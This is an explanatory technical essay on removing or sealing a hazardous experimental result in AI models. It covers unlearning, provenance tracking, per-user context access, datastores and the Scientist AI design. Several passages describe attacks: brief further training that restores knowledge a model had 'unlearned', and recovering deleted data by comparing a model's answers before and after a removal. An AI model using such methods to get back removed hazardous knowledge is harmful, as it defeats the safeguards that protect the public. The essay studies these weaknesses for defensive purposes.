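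Another option is to split the data. In *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets*, da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) train a separate network on each part of a dataset, then train another network to sample from the product of their distributions. This last network is needed because multiplying or averaging the separate networks' individual choices doesn't produce the right distribution, but training it doesn't use the data again. They designed the method for speed and for data spread over many owners. To remove a result, a laboratory could retrain the one network that had learned from it, then train a new combining network, much as in SISA.

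Simply leaving out one network would give a slightly wrong result, because each network contains a share of the prior. In the running example, with one result per network, dropping the fourth would also remove a quarter of the prior's precision, so the posterior mean would be 0.4/3.75 = 0.107 instead of 0.1.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, use GFlowNet-style training to remove something from an existing network, in this case a concept such as a cartoon character from an image generator. Their target distribution is

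$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{-E(x)},$$

where $E(x)$ is zero for images with little sign of the concept and rises as the sign gets stronger. Acceptable images keep their old proportions relative to one another. If $E(x)$ were the log-likelihood of a deleted result, this would be the division rule.

But penalizing a concept has a different effect from removing a record. Suppose the laboratory treated "effects above 1" as the unwanted concept and eliminated them from its posterior. The mean would fall only from 0.6 to 0.45, because the probabilities of effects below 1 would keep the same proportions to one another, which still reflect the 2.6. This would remove the dangerous conclusion but leave much of the evidence for it. The penalty would also suppress that conclusion if other, harmless results supported it.

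### How well unlearning holds in language models

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over a large language model's weights, so unlearning methods for these models usually train them to do badly on the unwanted material while preserving their other abilities. Gray and Smith's *Technologist Roundtable* (2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of researchers and data protection regulators. The experts agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters to block unwanted outputs. They also said that information in the weights is "tangled up", so removing dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, for example, may impair a model's performance on science in general, or even on essay writing.

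Filters leave the information in the weights, and experiments suggest that approximate unlearning often does too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on the others, which couldn't be guessed from the retraining data. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the information must still have been in the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods.

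In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate another that had never received the unwanted data, which is about as good a training target as unlearning could have. The model's answers changed, but a little further training still brought the old ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialized network on an unlearned model's outputs, it learned the behaviour without the hidden ability.

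One practical method starts from a copy of the unlearned model with partly randomised weights. More randomisation makes removal more robust but requires more computation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. At that ratio, using the method on a large model would still take much of the computation needed to retrain it.

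Distillation can drop knowledge that no longer affects the unlearned model's outputs, but it copies any influence that remains in them, so it also depends on the quality of the earlier unlearning. If the unlearned model still put the laboratory's effect at 0.3 instead of 0.1, a fresh network trained on its answers would learn the 0.3, much like the student networks in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*.

The alternative is to keep the material out of training from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered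 models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a laboratory would have to control separately what enters the context.

Filtering targets a topic rather than a single record, which helps when related documents would otherwise reveal the same information. But it requires the laboratory to recognise the hazard before training. If a result's danger becomes clear only after training, the result is already in the weights, and filtering it out means retraining.

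Defenders of approximate unlearning can argue that it is useful even when imperfect, because each obstacle excludes some attackers. Someone who can only query a model can't retrain it, and even someone with the weights needs skill, computation and suitable data to do so. This argument is reasonable for broad abilities, such as planning laboratory work, where an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. It is weaker for a single hazardous result, because once one person has recovered the 2.6, others can get it from them without using the model.

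## What remains after an observation has been dropped

Suppose the laboratory keeps its four results in a context set so that it doesn't have to retrain the network. If the operator leaves out the 2.6, the network returns exactly what it would have returned from the other three. This guarantee covers only that network's output on that input. By then, people and programs may have used the 2.6 for months to write notes, choose experiments and answer questions, and any of these could reintroduce it.

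### Records written with the help of the result

A derived record is anything made using an observation and kept afterwards, for example a note that gives the mean effect as 0.6. If the software puts this note in a later prompt, the model still gets most of what the deleted result, 2.6, contributed. Anyone with the note and the other results can recover the deleted one exactly, since 5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.6.

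An automated research system can produce many such records. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works on them for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the outputs to a shared store, and queries the store to choose the next cycle's tasks. An average run includes about 200 of these tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. If a hazardous result entered the store in the third of 20 cycles, up to 170 later tasks could depend on it, along with the three or four reports that the system writes at the end.

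Every statement in Kosmos's reports cites either a paper or the code behind it. These citations are a form of provenance (information about how a record was made), and they let an operator quickly find the statements that rest directly on a deleted result. Indirect links are harder to find, because a statement may cite an analysis that never mentions the deleted hazardous number, even though Kosmos ran that analysis only because of that number.

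The usual remedy is to list each record's inputs when the record is written, then follow those links from a deleted source to everything derived from it. For conversations with language models, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing both the content and every message derived from it. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, lists the conversations that support each stored relation. When an operator deletes a conversation, the software removes only the relations that no other conversation supports, and withdraws the affected summaries until it has rewritten them.

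This rule works for a fact that two conversations stated, but it would fail for a calculated number. The note giving a mean of 0.6 was based on four results. With one dropped, the rule would keep the note because three results still support it, even though their mean is 0.1. The laboratory would have to recalculate the mean.

The order of repairs matters because the model might read an old note while the software is still rewriting others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a "barrier-first" procedure that withdraws everything derived from the deleted source, then restores each record only after checking it and everything it depends on. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) develops such a method.

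All of this requires complete provenance, which *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of deletion in AI agents, treats as an idealised upper bound. *MemShift* (2026) warns that even a list of what a model read or cited when it wrote a record can miss dependencies. For example, the software might have selected the other items in the prompt because they resembled the 2.6. *Always-On Agents* points out that if software condenses several notes into one and discards the links, the summary can no longer be traced to its sources. The operator would then have to delete the whole summary or accept the risk that it still reflects the dropped observation.

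The same problem is worse for observations held in weights. With a context set, a log can be used to find which outputs had the 2.6 among their inputs. But if a network was trained on the 2.6, that value may have affected any of its answers, so a list of derived records is only sure to be complete if it includes everything the network has produced since training. Retraining the network doesn't change any of those records.

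### Experiments that the result prompted

Suppose the laboratory was surprised by the 2.6, repeated the experiment and got 2.4. All five results together give a posterior mean of 5.4/6 = 0.9. Dropping only the 2.6 gives 2.8/5 = 0.56, and dropping both the 2.6 and the 2.4 gives 0.4/4 = 0.1.

A network that answers 0.56 is correct, since that is the posterior mean for the four results it was given. But if the 2.6 had never occurred, the laboratory wouldn't have run the repeat, and the answer would be 0.1. So the meaning of exact removal, "as if the observation had never been used", depends on whether the decision to run the repeat counts as a use.

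Deleting both numbers may not be enough either, because the choice of experiment is also evidence. Suppose the laboratory repeats a measurement only when it exceeds 2, and its calendar still lists the repeat. Someone who knows the rule and has the three ordinary results can infer that the missing one was above 2. That inference alone raises the posterior mean from 0.1 to 0.57, almost as high as the 0.6 that the 2.6 would give. If the dataset also still contains the 2.4, the mean is 0.89, compared with 0.90 from all five results.

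Bayes' rule shows why this happens only after the deletion. Let $a$ be the decision to run the repeat, $D$ the data at the time and $z$ the result that was later removed. While $z$ is still in the data,

$$p(a \mid \theta, D) = p(a \mid D),$$

because the laboratory based its decision on the data and had no other access to $\theta$. The decision has the same probability under every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the posterior. Without $z$, the probability becomes

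$$p(a \mid \theta, D\setminus z) = \int p(a \mid D\setminus z, z)\, p(z \mid \theta)\, dz.$$

This does depend on $\theta$, since a larger effect makes a high result, and therefore a repeat, more likely.

In some AI systems, nearly every experiment depends on earlier results. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that keeps a weighted list of candidate scientific models. At each step, the program runs the experiment it expects to best distinguish them, then updates the weights. In the chemistry tests, it started with three results and chose 22 further experiments. A single starting result could have influenced all 22 choices.

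Murphy assumes that the program's choices depend only on the recorded history and the background information it was given. Deleting a result breaks this assumption, because later choices depend on something no longer on record. The deleted result may also have changed the list of candidates. When the existing candidates predict badly, a language model reads the data and proposes new ones, and the program keeps only those that score best. Recalculating the weights won't remove a candidate that was proposed because of the deleted result, or restore one that the result eliminated.

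The safety officer could discard every experiment chosen after the hazardous result. In the chemistry example, removing one of the starting results would then leave two experiments out of 25. Rerunning the selection without the deleted result and keeping the experiments that the program would still have chosen would waste less. This works only until the program selects a different experiment, which nobody has run. The laboratory could avoid the problem by fixing its schedule in advance, but it would then lose the efficiency that adaptive selection is meant to provide.

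None of this depends on where the model holds its data. A network retrained on 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 2.4 would also answer 0.56.

### Comparing answers from before and after

Someone who asked for the posterior mean before and after the removal has two numbers, 0.6 and 0.1. If they also know how many results the model had each time, they can recover the missing one:

$$5 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.1 = 2.6.$$

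If the model also reports variances, someone trying to recover the deleted result doesn't need the counts, because 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.25 = 4. Means rounded to one decimal place would still narrow the deleted result to between 2.15 and 3.05. But with a thousand results, the same rounding would leave an uncertainty of about 100 in either direction, which would hide the deleted result completely.

Similar calculations work on some real models. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect recovery of data points deleted from linear regression models. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) examines the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is closer to a context set because it stores its examples. It gives each new item the label of the closest stored example. Someone could recover a deleted item completely just by querying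 the classifier before and after the deletion.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who has a candidate item and wants to know whether an operator removed it. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, deletes items from them, and trains a classifier to recognise how the answers change. The researchers measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that the attack ranks a removed item above one that was never used. Against a decision tree that hadn't overfitted its data, an ordinary attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, the same as guessing. An attack with access to the model from both before and after the removal had an AUC of 0.89. The removal therefore exposed an item that had been fairly well hidden. An outsider with a list of possible dangerous mutations could test each one in this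 way.

Chen and colleagues found three effective defences: publishing only the most likely label, adjusting how confident the reported probabilities are, and using differential privacy. The first two are unsuitable for a model that is supposed to report accurate probabilities. Differential privacy adds random noise to the training or the output, so that including or excluding any one observation makes little difference to the output. In the running example, the 2.6 shifts the mean by 0.5, so the noise would have to be at least about 0.5, which is as large as the posterior standard deviation after the removal. In a dataset of a thousand results the noise could be tiny, but a single result usually matters much less there.

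Removing several results at once makes it harder to isolate any one of them, though Chen and colleagues' attack still worked on results removed in groups. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to the model from both before and after the removal also exposes data that the operator kept.

#### Deletions that depend on earlier answers

Laboratories often remove a result because of something they learned from the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) shows that such deletions can invalidate the guarantee of SISA, a method that trains separate models on random shards of the data. The guarantee assumes that nobody chooses deletions using information about the random split.

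Their example has two copies of every training item, spread at random over three shards. Each shard's model memorises its own items, and the three models vote. About two thirds of the items have their copies in different shards, so two models give the right label and the vote is correct. If users then delete exactly the items that the system gets right, every remaining item has both copies in the same shard, and the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two thirds right, so SISA's output no longer matches that of retraining. Gupta and colleagues also demonstrated the failure with neural networks on three image datasets, where modest noise during training stopped their attack.

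This problem doesn't affect methods that use no randomness, such as a network with fixed weights that reads all the remaining observations. It probably does affect a prompt with randomly chosen examples if the operator keeps the original draw after a deletion.

Even perfect retraining can leave a deleted observation recoverable. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) describes a dataset that contains −2, 2 and a secret number, either −1 or 1. A program publishes the sum, which equals the secret number. If the sum is negative, users delete all the negative numbers, which leaves 2. Otherwise they delete the positive ones, which leaves −2. The program then publishes the new sum. Someone who knows how the users behave can work out the deleted secret from the new sum alone, even though the program computed it correctly from the remaining data. As with the laboratory's repeat experiment,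 the remaining records depend on the deleted one.

Chourasia and Shah also prove that a system that saves partial calculations to speed up later deletions can gradually reveal a deleted record over many releases, even if each release looks safe by itself. They therefore require deletion methods to keep no hidden state and recommend differential privacy for the records that remain.

Observations held in weights are also exposed to these attacks, and most of the experiments above used trained models. But retraining introduces random differences that can obscure a comparison between the old and new versions. A context-set model with fixed weights avoids these differences, so a context set may be the riskier design in this respect. An operator can withdraw the old version but not the answers people have already saved. Access rules that keep both versions in use make the comparison even easier.

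### Inferring the result from related facts

Suppose the 2.6 was an effect measured at a full dose. The laboratory's other records include an effect of 1.3 at half the dose, and the model has learned from a textbook that effects of this kind are proportional to dose. A capable model retrained without the 2.6 could still predict it, so the laboratory could achieve exact removal without making the model forget the value.

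In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models could infer facts that no single training document states. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training document identified it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training on about 5,000 examples per place, the models could often name the city or its country, or say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, and in another test the models failed entirely on some mathematical functions.

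GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after training on thousands of them. But it had to answer without reasoning in writing about the prompt, which current models do routinely, so the result is little evidence that a context set offers protection with current models.

Newer tests cover facts that an unlearning method has supposedly removed. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model became much less certain that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still retained the facts that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns the building.

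In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to break such chains in two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using family ties and other relations from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny are siblings, for example, may still retain the fact that both are Arthur's children. The researchers searched each model for chains of facts that imply the target fact, then compared unlearning only the target, unlearning every supporting fact too, and unlearning a "minimum cut". A minimum cut is a set of facts that breaks every chain they found and has the lowest total weight, where a fact's weight is higher if the model is more confident about it.

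The table shows results for one unlearning method, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while continuing to train on facts the model should keep. The forgetting score runs from 0, where the chains are as strong as before, to 1, where they are all broken. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model answered as before.

| What the method unlearned | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts |
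|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing more of the supporting facts makes the target harder to infer but damages other knowledge, and on Gemma the minimum cut still left many chains in place. The size of the problem varied with the method, and on Qwen the other four methods scored about 0.8 even when they unlearned only the target. The score measures whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model combines them. Wang and colleagues chose the 100 targets with the most supporting chains, so these were hard cases. With 200 targets, the average score for the minimum cut on Qwen fell from 0.92 to 0.73.

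A laboratory could apply the same idea to its dose records. Deleting either the 1.3 or the rule about doses would break the inference, but many harmless predictions rely on the rule, so the 1.3 is better to remove. If the 1.3 is in a context set, the operator can leave it out, ask the hazardous question again and see immediately whether the prediction changes. If it's in the weights, each attempt requires more training. Leaving an observation out of a context set doesn't remove facts the model learned in pretraining, which it can combine with whatever remains in the prompt.

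### Transcripts that become training data

An operator may save a model's conversations and use them to train its next version. If the 2.6 was in the context during one of those conversations, training can turn it into an absorbed observation.

Searching the transcripts for "2.6" would miss much of the risk, because the number doesn't have to appear in them to influence a network trained on them. Suppose the transcripts contain only the model's answers to questions about the chance that the effect exceeds some value. Two answers, 50% for 0.6 and 18.6% for 1, are enough to fix the posterior mean at 0.6 and the variance at 0.2. A network trained on many such answers would absorb the dataset's information without receiving any of the results. In another test by Treutlein and colleagues, models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, which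 suggests that language models can do something similar.

A log of context items provides a better filter, because the operator can use it to exclude every transcript whose context contained the 2.6 or a record derived from it, whatever the answers look like. This works only if someone recognises the hazard before the training run, so it makes sense to hold new transcripts back for a while. The operator should also record which transcripts each model version was trained on, so that if a hazardous one gets through, they know which versions to retrain.

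No such filter is available for the transcripts of a network that already has the 2.6 in its weights, because any of them may reflect the result. Reusing these transcripts can also undo a compute-intensive removal, since a network retrained without the 2.6 can relearn the 0.6 from the old network's answers.

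## Sealing a result so that only some queries can use it

If the laboratory holds its results in a context set, it can make a small change to the removal procedure so that only the biosafety staff can use the 2.6 result. The software leaves the result out whenever someone without permission asks a question, instead of removing it once for everybody.

### A different context for each query

Each record carries a list of the people who may read it. When a user $u$ submits a query $q$, the software collects the records that $u$ may read,

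$$C_u = \{i \in D : u \text{ may read } i\},$$

and returns $F_w(q, C_u)$. The biosafety staff get answers based on all four results, and everyone else gets answers based on the other three. Rewording the question doesn't help outsiders, because no wording adds a record to $C_u$. As with removal, the guarantee covers only the input, so a network that had absorbed the 2.6 in training could still use it for anyone.

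A network that holds its results in the weights gives every user the same answers. The laboratory could train a second network without the 2.6 and send outsiders' queries there, which is reasonable for one sealed result. But ten sealed results, each with its own list of readers, could require up to 1,024 networks, one for each combination of results a user may draw on. A context-set model handles every combination with the same weights.

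Permissions must also cover anything derived from the original files. The mean of 0.6 in the note was computed from all four results, so only people who may read all four should be able to read the note. A key-value cache computed with the 2.6 in the prompt also depends on that result. If the prompt puts the records that everyone may read before the restricted ones, causal masking prevents the restricted results from affecting the first part of the cache, so everyone can share one copy of that part.

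Software that searches for the five most relevant records should check permissions before it searches. If it picked five and then dropped the sealed record, an outsider would get four and could infer that something was missing. A message such as "you may not use one of the relevant records" would also reveal the omission. It is safer to answer from the permitted records and attach the same notice to every answer, saying that the answer reflects only what the user may read.

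An admitted query has full use of the result, so anyone allowed to make one can learn the number. A member of the biosafety staff can ask for the 2.6 directly, and even if the network didn't output it, they could calculate it from the mean if they had the other three results. Security therefore depends on the access rule and the store, and so on who can edit the permission lists, copy the files or log in as a member of staff. These are ordinary computer security problems, and solving them doesn't require understanding what the network has learned.

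A rule based on the user's identity is safer than one based on the query's topic. Suppose a classifier admitted any query that looked like defensive work and wrongly let through one malicious query in a thousand. An attacker may need only one success, and a thousand independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one.

### Why an instruction is not a seal

It would be simpler to leave the 2.6 in everyone's context with an instruction not to use it when answering outsiders, but the network would still compute its answer from an input that contains the number. To comply fully, it would have to work out what it would have answered without the 2.6, including the larger variance, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. It might move the mean only to 0.2, or overcorrect to −0.1. The laboratory could check by running the same query without the 2.6, but that run would already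 give it the right answer, so it wouldn't need the instruction.

An older experiment shows how much a prompt's contents can affect answers even when nobody asks about them. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for four text-classification tasks, with four labelled examples in each prompt. An attacker submitted a text and checked the probability the model gave to the correct label, which tended to be higher if the text was one of the four. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the last layer of GPT-2 to about the same accuracy and ran the attack on the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of examples the attacker identified while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other texts.

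| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning examples | Number of fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.2% | 0.1% | 512 |
| CommitmentBank | 27.2% | 5.1% | 16 |
| SST-2 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 5,536 |
| TREC | 1.9% | 0.3% | 32 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the number of examples, since one example of four can influence a model more than one of 5,536. The rates also varied widely between prompts, and when the attacker was allowed to wrongly flag one text in ten, fine-tuning leaked slightly more than prompting on TREC. A larger version of GPT-2 leaked less than a smaller one, so current models may leak even less. The prompts didn't tell the model to ignore the examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such an instruction would help. But it does show that an outsider can use a model's ordinary answers to detect that an item is in the prompt.

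Duan and colleagues defended against the attack by averaging the answers of many models with different prompts. With 16 models, the attack did little better than guessing. Averaging reduces each example's influence but doesn't remove it. If the laboratory gave each of its four results to a separate copy of its network and averaged the posterior means, the 2.6 would still raise the average from 0.07 to 0.375.

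### The price of holding a result in context

If the seal works, this kind of leak affects only admitted queries, because the others run without the result. Admitted queries also take more computation, and models can get worse at using a context as it fills up. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found such interference with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and for their largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

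In return, the model can often do more with a fact in its prompt than with one it learned by fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two using invented facts that the model couldn't already know. In one dataset, each sentence gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as "the director of a certain film". The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong. It did worse than random guessing among the four options because it preferred names that it had been trained to produce.

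The advantage was large for conclusions that combine two statements and smaller for simple comparisons between nonsense words. It nearly disappeared when the model drew conclusions about a category from a single fact. Training worked better than prompting in the earlier experiment with hidden cities, so it may work better when a conclusion depends on many weak pieces of evidence.

The laboratory's biosafety staff could therefore ask which mutation produced an effect of 2.6, even if the record only lists effects by mutation. A fine-tuned network might fail to answer that question but still answer correctly when asked what effect the mutation produced, so an auditor checking whether a network had learned the result would need to ask both questions.

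Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model write inferences from the documents and adding them to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, fine-tuning then did better than prompting. But the added inferences make removal harder. In one version, the model had the whole dataset in its prompt while it wrote inferences from each document, so the 2.6 could affect the text written for every other document. The laboratory would have to generate all that text again without the 2.6 before retraining.

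### Text held in a searchable datastore

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so some designs keep text in a datastore and search it during each prediction. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-weight model only on text with few legal restrictions, such as old books and openly licensed code, and put riskier text in a datastore.

In the more successful of their two versions, the datastore has one entry for each token. The entry's key is a vector that encodes the text before the token, and its value is the token itself. To predict the next token, the program encodes the current text, finds the entries with the closest keys, and turns their values into a distribution $P_{\text{store}}$. It then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

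$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{store}}(y \mid x).$$

The other version finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, as a context-set system would.

Min and colleagues compared both methods with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Averaged over eight kinds of text, most unlike the training data, perplexity was 19.0 without the datastore, 16.9 with passages in the prompt, 12.0 with the mixing method and 11.3 for Pythia. Mixing closed about 90% of the gap, but this average combines domains where it beat Pythia, such as news and email, with books, where it closed only 28%. Both methods were considerably slower than the model alone.

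To seal a result, the search can skip datastore entries that the user isn't allowed to read. The operator can also remove a document by deleting its entries, and the removal is exact if the training text contained no copy of the document. To remove a single sentence, the operator also has to re-encode the text after it, because the keys for that text depend on the sentence. Large datastores need an approximate search index, and if the index groups entries around averages, as k-means does, exact removal may require rebuilding it.

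To test removal, Min and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each Harry Potter book when the other six were in the datastore. The average perplexity was 12.9. With no Harry Potter books in the datastore, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model without a datastore. The remaining benefit came from other books, which were still allowed to influence the prediction, as the laboratory's three ordinary results are.

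### Facts moved to an external database

SILO keeps risky documents out of training. A limited-memory language model trains on documents containing facts it will later look up, but in a way that discourages it from memorising them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and 15 August 1769. They placed a database query before each value in the training text and excluded the value's tokens from the loss, so the model learns to write the query rather than recall the value. When the model generates text, software runs the query and inserts the value of the closest match.

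This improved factual accuracy. In biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, a reference source supported 31.9% of the statements, compared with 14.0% for the same model trained normally and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. But the method requires annotating the training text and uses extra tokens for queries. Zhao and colleagues also tested removal on a benchmark of fictional authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one trained without those facts, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

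However, deleting an entry removes only the value that a query would return. The model still trains on the text after each value, and that text may depend on the value. If a report gives an effect of 2.6 and then calls it "far above the danger threshold", the model trains on that phrase. With the database switched off, Zhao and colleagues' model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly. It completed 58.1% with the database on, and the normally trained model completed 52.0%. Some of the answers given without the database were probably guessable, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights.

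Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tried to separate what survives in the weights from what survives in the database. They deleted facts, including versions under alternative names, in 12,228 test cases, and asked about each with the database on and off. With it off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. With it on, the outcome depended on what else the database contained:

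| Database | Correct with the fact present | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The published one | 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | 46% | 7.2% |
| Paraphrases with the same answer added | 33% | 13.6% |

The surviving answers came almost entirely from neighbouring entries. For example, an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government can answer a question about the capital after the original entry has been removed. In the last row, the model kept about two-fifths of its original accuracy, though Raeesi and Roed built that database as a hard case. The 0.11% is encouraging but may understate what the weights hold. The model got fewer than half the questions right even with the facts present, and further training can bring back knowledge that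 direct questions don't reveal.

The original design also handles only facts that fit its three-part format. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces that format with free-text passages, each linked to its source document, and searches them using the model's internal vectors instead of a written query. An operator can add new text to the store without training the model on it, which would suit a laboratory because the weights would never absorb the new results. But each key again depends on the text before it, so removing one fact exactly can require re-encoding the rest of its document. A search that returns only the closest entry also can't replace a posterior. If the biosafety staff's search returned the 2.6, they would get one measurement rather than an estimate based on all four.

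### Experts that can be left out

Designers can also seal data held in weights if they keep those weights separate from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Each data owner gets a copy of a model trained on public data and trains one new expert on their own dataset, next to a frozen public expert. The router has a separate row of weights for each expert, and each owner trains their expert's row only on their own data. The owners can then combine their experts without joint training.

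Leaving out an expert and its row exactly removes the whole dataset's influence, because no other part of the model trained on it. The operator can choose whether to do this for each query, so biosafety staff could use an expert trained on restricted results while everyone else's queries ran without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that must respect each engineer's access to internal code.

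An optional step for improving the router weakens the guarantee. Owners pick out public texts that resemble their private data, and the operator adjusts all the rows on the combined selection. Each row can then reflect what was in the other owners' datasets. A laboratory that wants exact removal should skip this step or, after removing a dataset, repeat it without the texts that dataset's owner picked.

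Adding experts for seven datasets, such as news and academic papers, improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. The combined model also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so in this test the separation did not measurably hurt performance. Users who aren't allowed to use any of the experts would get only the public model's performance.

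The operator can remove only whole datasets. If the restricted expert had trained on ten reports and the laboratory had to remove one, it would need to retrain the expert on the other nine. Every group of results with its own list of readers also needs its own expert, so this design works better for a few broad levels of access than for separate permissions on each result.

### Contexts compressed into trained states

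*Cartridges* (2025) compresses a long context into a smaller trained state, which the model loads in place of the text. A language model writes questions about the document for use in training. Some are about details such as a number or a date, and others require combining a fact from the document with one from outside it. A state trained on such questions could therefore hold both the 2.6 and conclusions that follow from it.

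If the laboratory trains one state per document, the software can load only the states that a user may read, and the operator can remove a document exactly by deleting its state. If all four results share a state, no separate part of it holds the 2.6, so the operator would have to train a new state on the other three results. That should still take much less computation than retraining the whole network. To seal the 2.6, the laboratory could keep both states, using the one with all four results for its biosafety staff and the one with three for everyone else. With many separate permissions, though, it would need a different shared state for every combination in use.

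## Where the Scientist AI proposal keeps its observations

The designs described so far let a builder decide which observations go in the weights and which go in the input. LawZero, a research organisation, is building a much broader model, the Scientist AI, which is meant to answer questions on any subject. Its published versions put nearly every observation in the weights. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as still under way, so nobody can yet test removal on a finished system. But one can trace on paper where a hazardous result would end up in the design.

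### A world model that trains an inference machine

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues uses two neural networks. The world model learns from observations and generates theories that could explain them, each consisting of statements about causes and effects. It should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, under a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the answer's probability averaged over the theories.

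The proposal separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works is often much easier than answering questions about it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although a network that plays well has to be large. That network can learn from practice games generated with the rules. Similarly, the world model can generate as many synthetic observations as the available computing power allows. The inference machine could in principle train on these alone, although its builders can add real data.

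The small version of the running example, in which the effect can only be 0, 1 or 2, shows what this means for removal. The world model samples an effect from its posterior, then generates a noisy measurement of it.

| | With the 2.6 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled theories with an effect of 1 or 2 | 74.1% | 25.3% |
| Synthetic measurements above 2 | 13.5% | 5.9% |

An inference machine trained on the left column learns to assign a 13.5% chance to a measurement above 2. Its estimate reflects the hazardous result, even though it never received the laboratory's record of it. Searching the synthetic data for 2.6 wouldn't reveal this influence, because it lies in how often high measurements occur. This route is inferred from the design, since Bengio and colleagues introduce synthetic data to reduce the need for real observations.

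Both networks therefore need correcting. Retraining only the world model leaves the inference machine outputting 13.5%, and if the operator corrects only the inference machine, the next round of synthetic data restores the old answer. The operator has to retrain the world model on the remaining observations (or retarget it, as with a GFlowNet), discard the old synthetic data, and train the inference machine on a newly generated set. More computation makes the inference machine a closer copy of the world model, including whatever the 2.6 contributed, so it doesn't weaken the contamination.

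The split between the world model and the inference machine has one advantage. If approximate unlearning left some knowledge of the result hidden in the world model's weights, a new inference machine trained from random weights would learn only what appears in the samples, as in the distillation experiments by Lee and colleagues.

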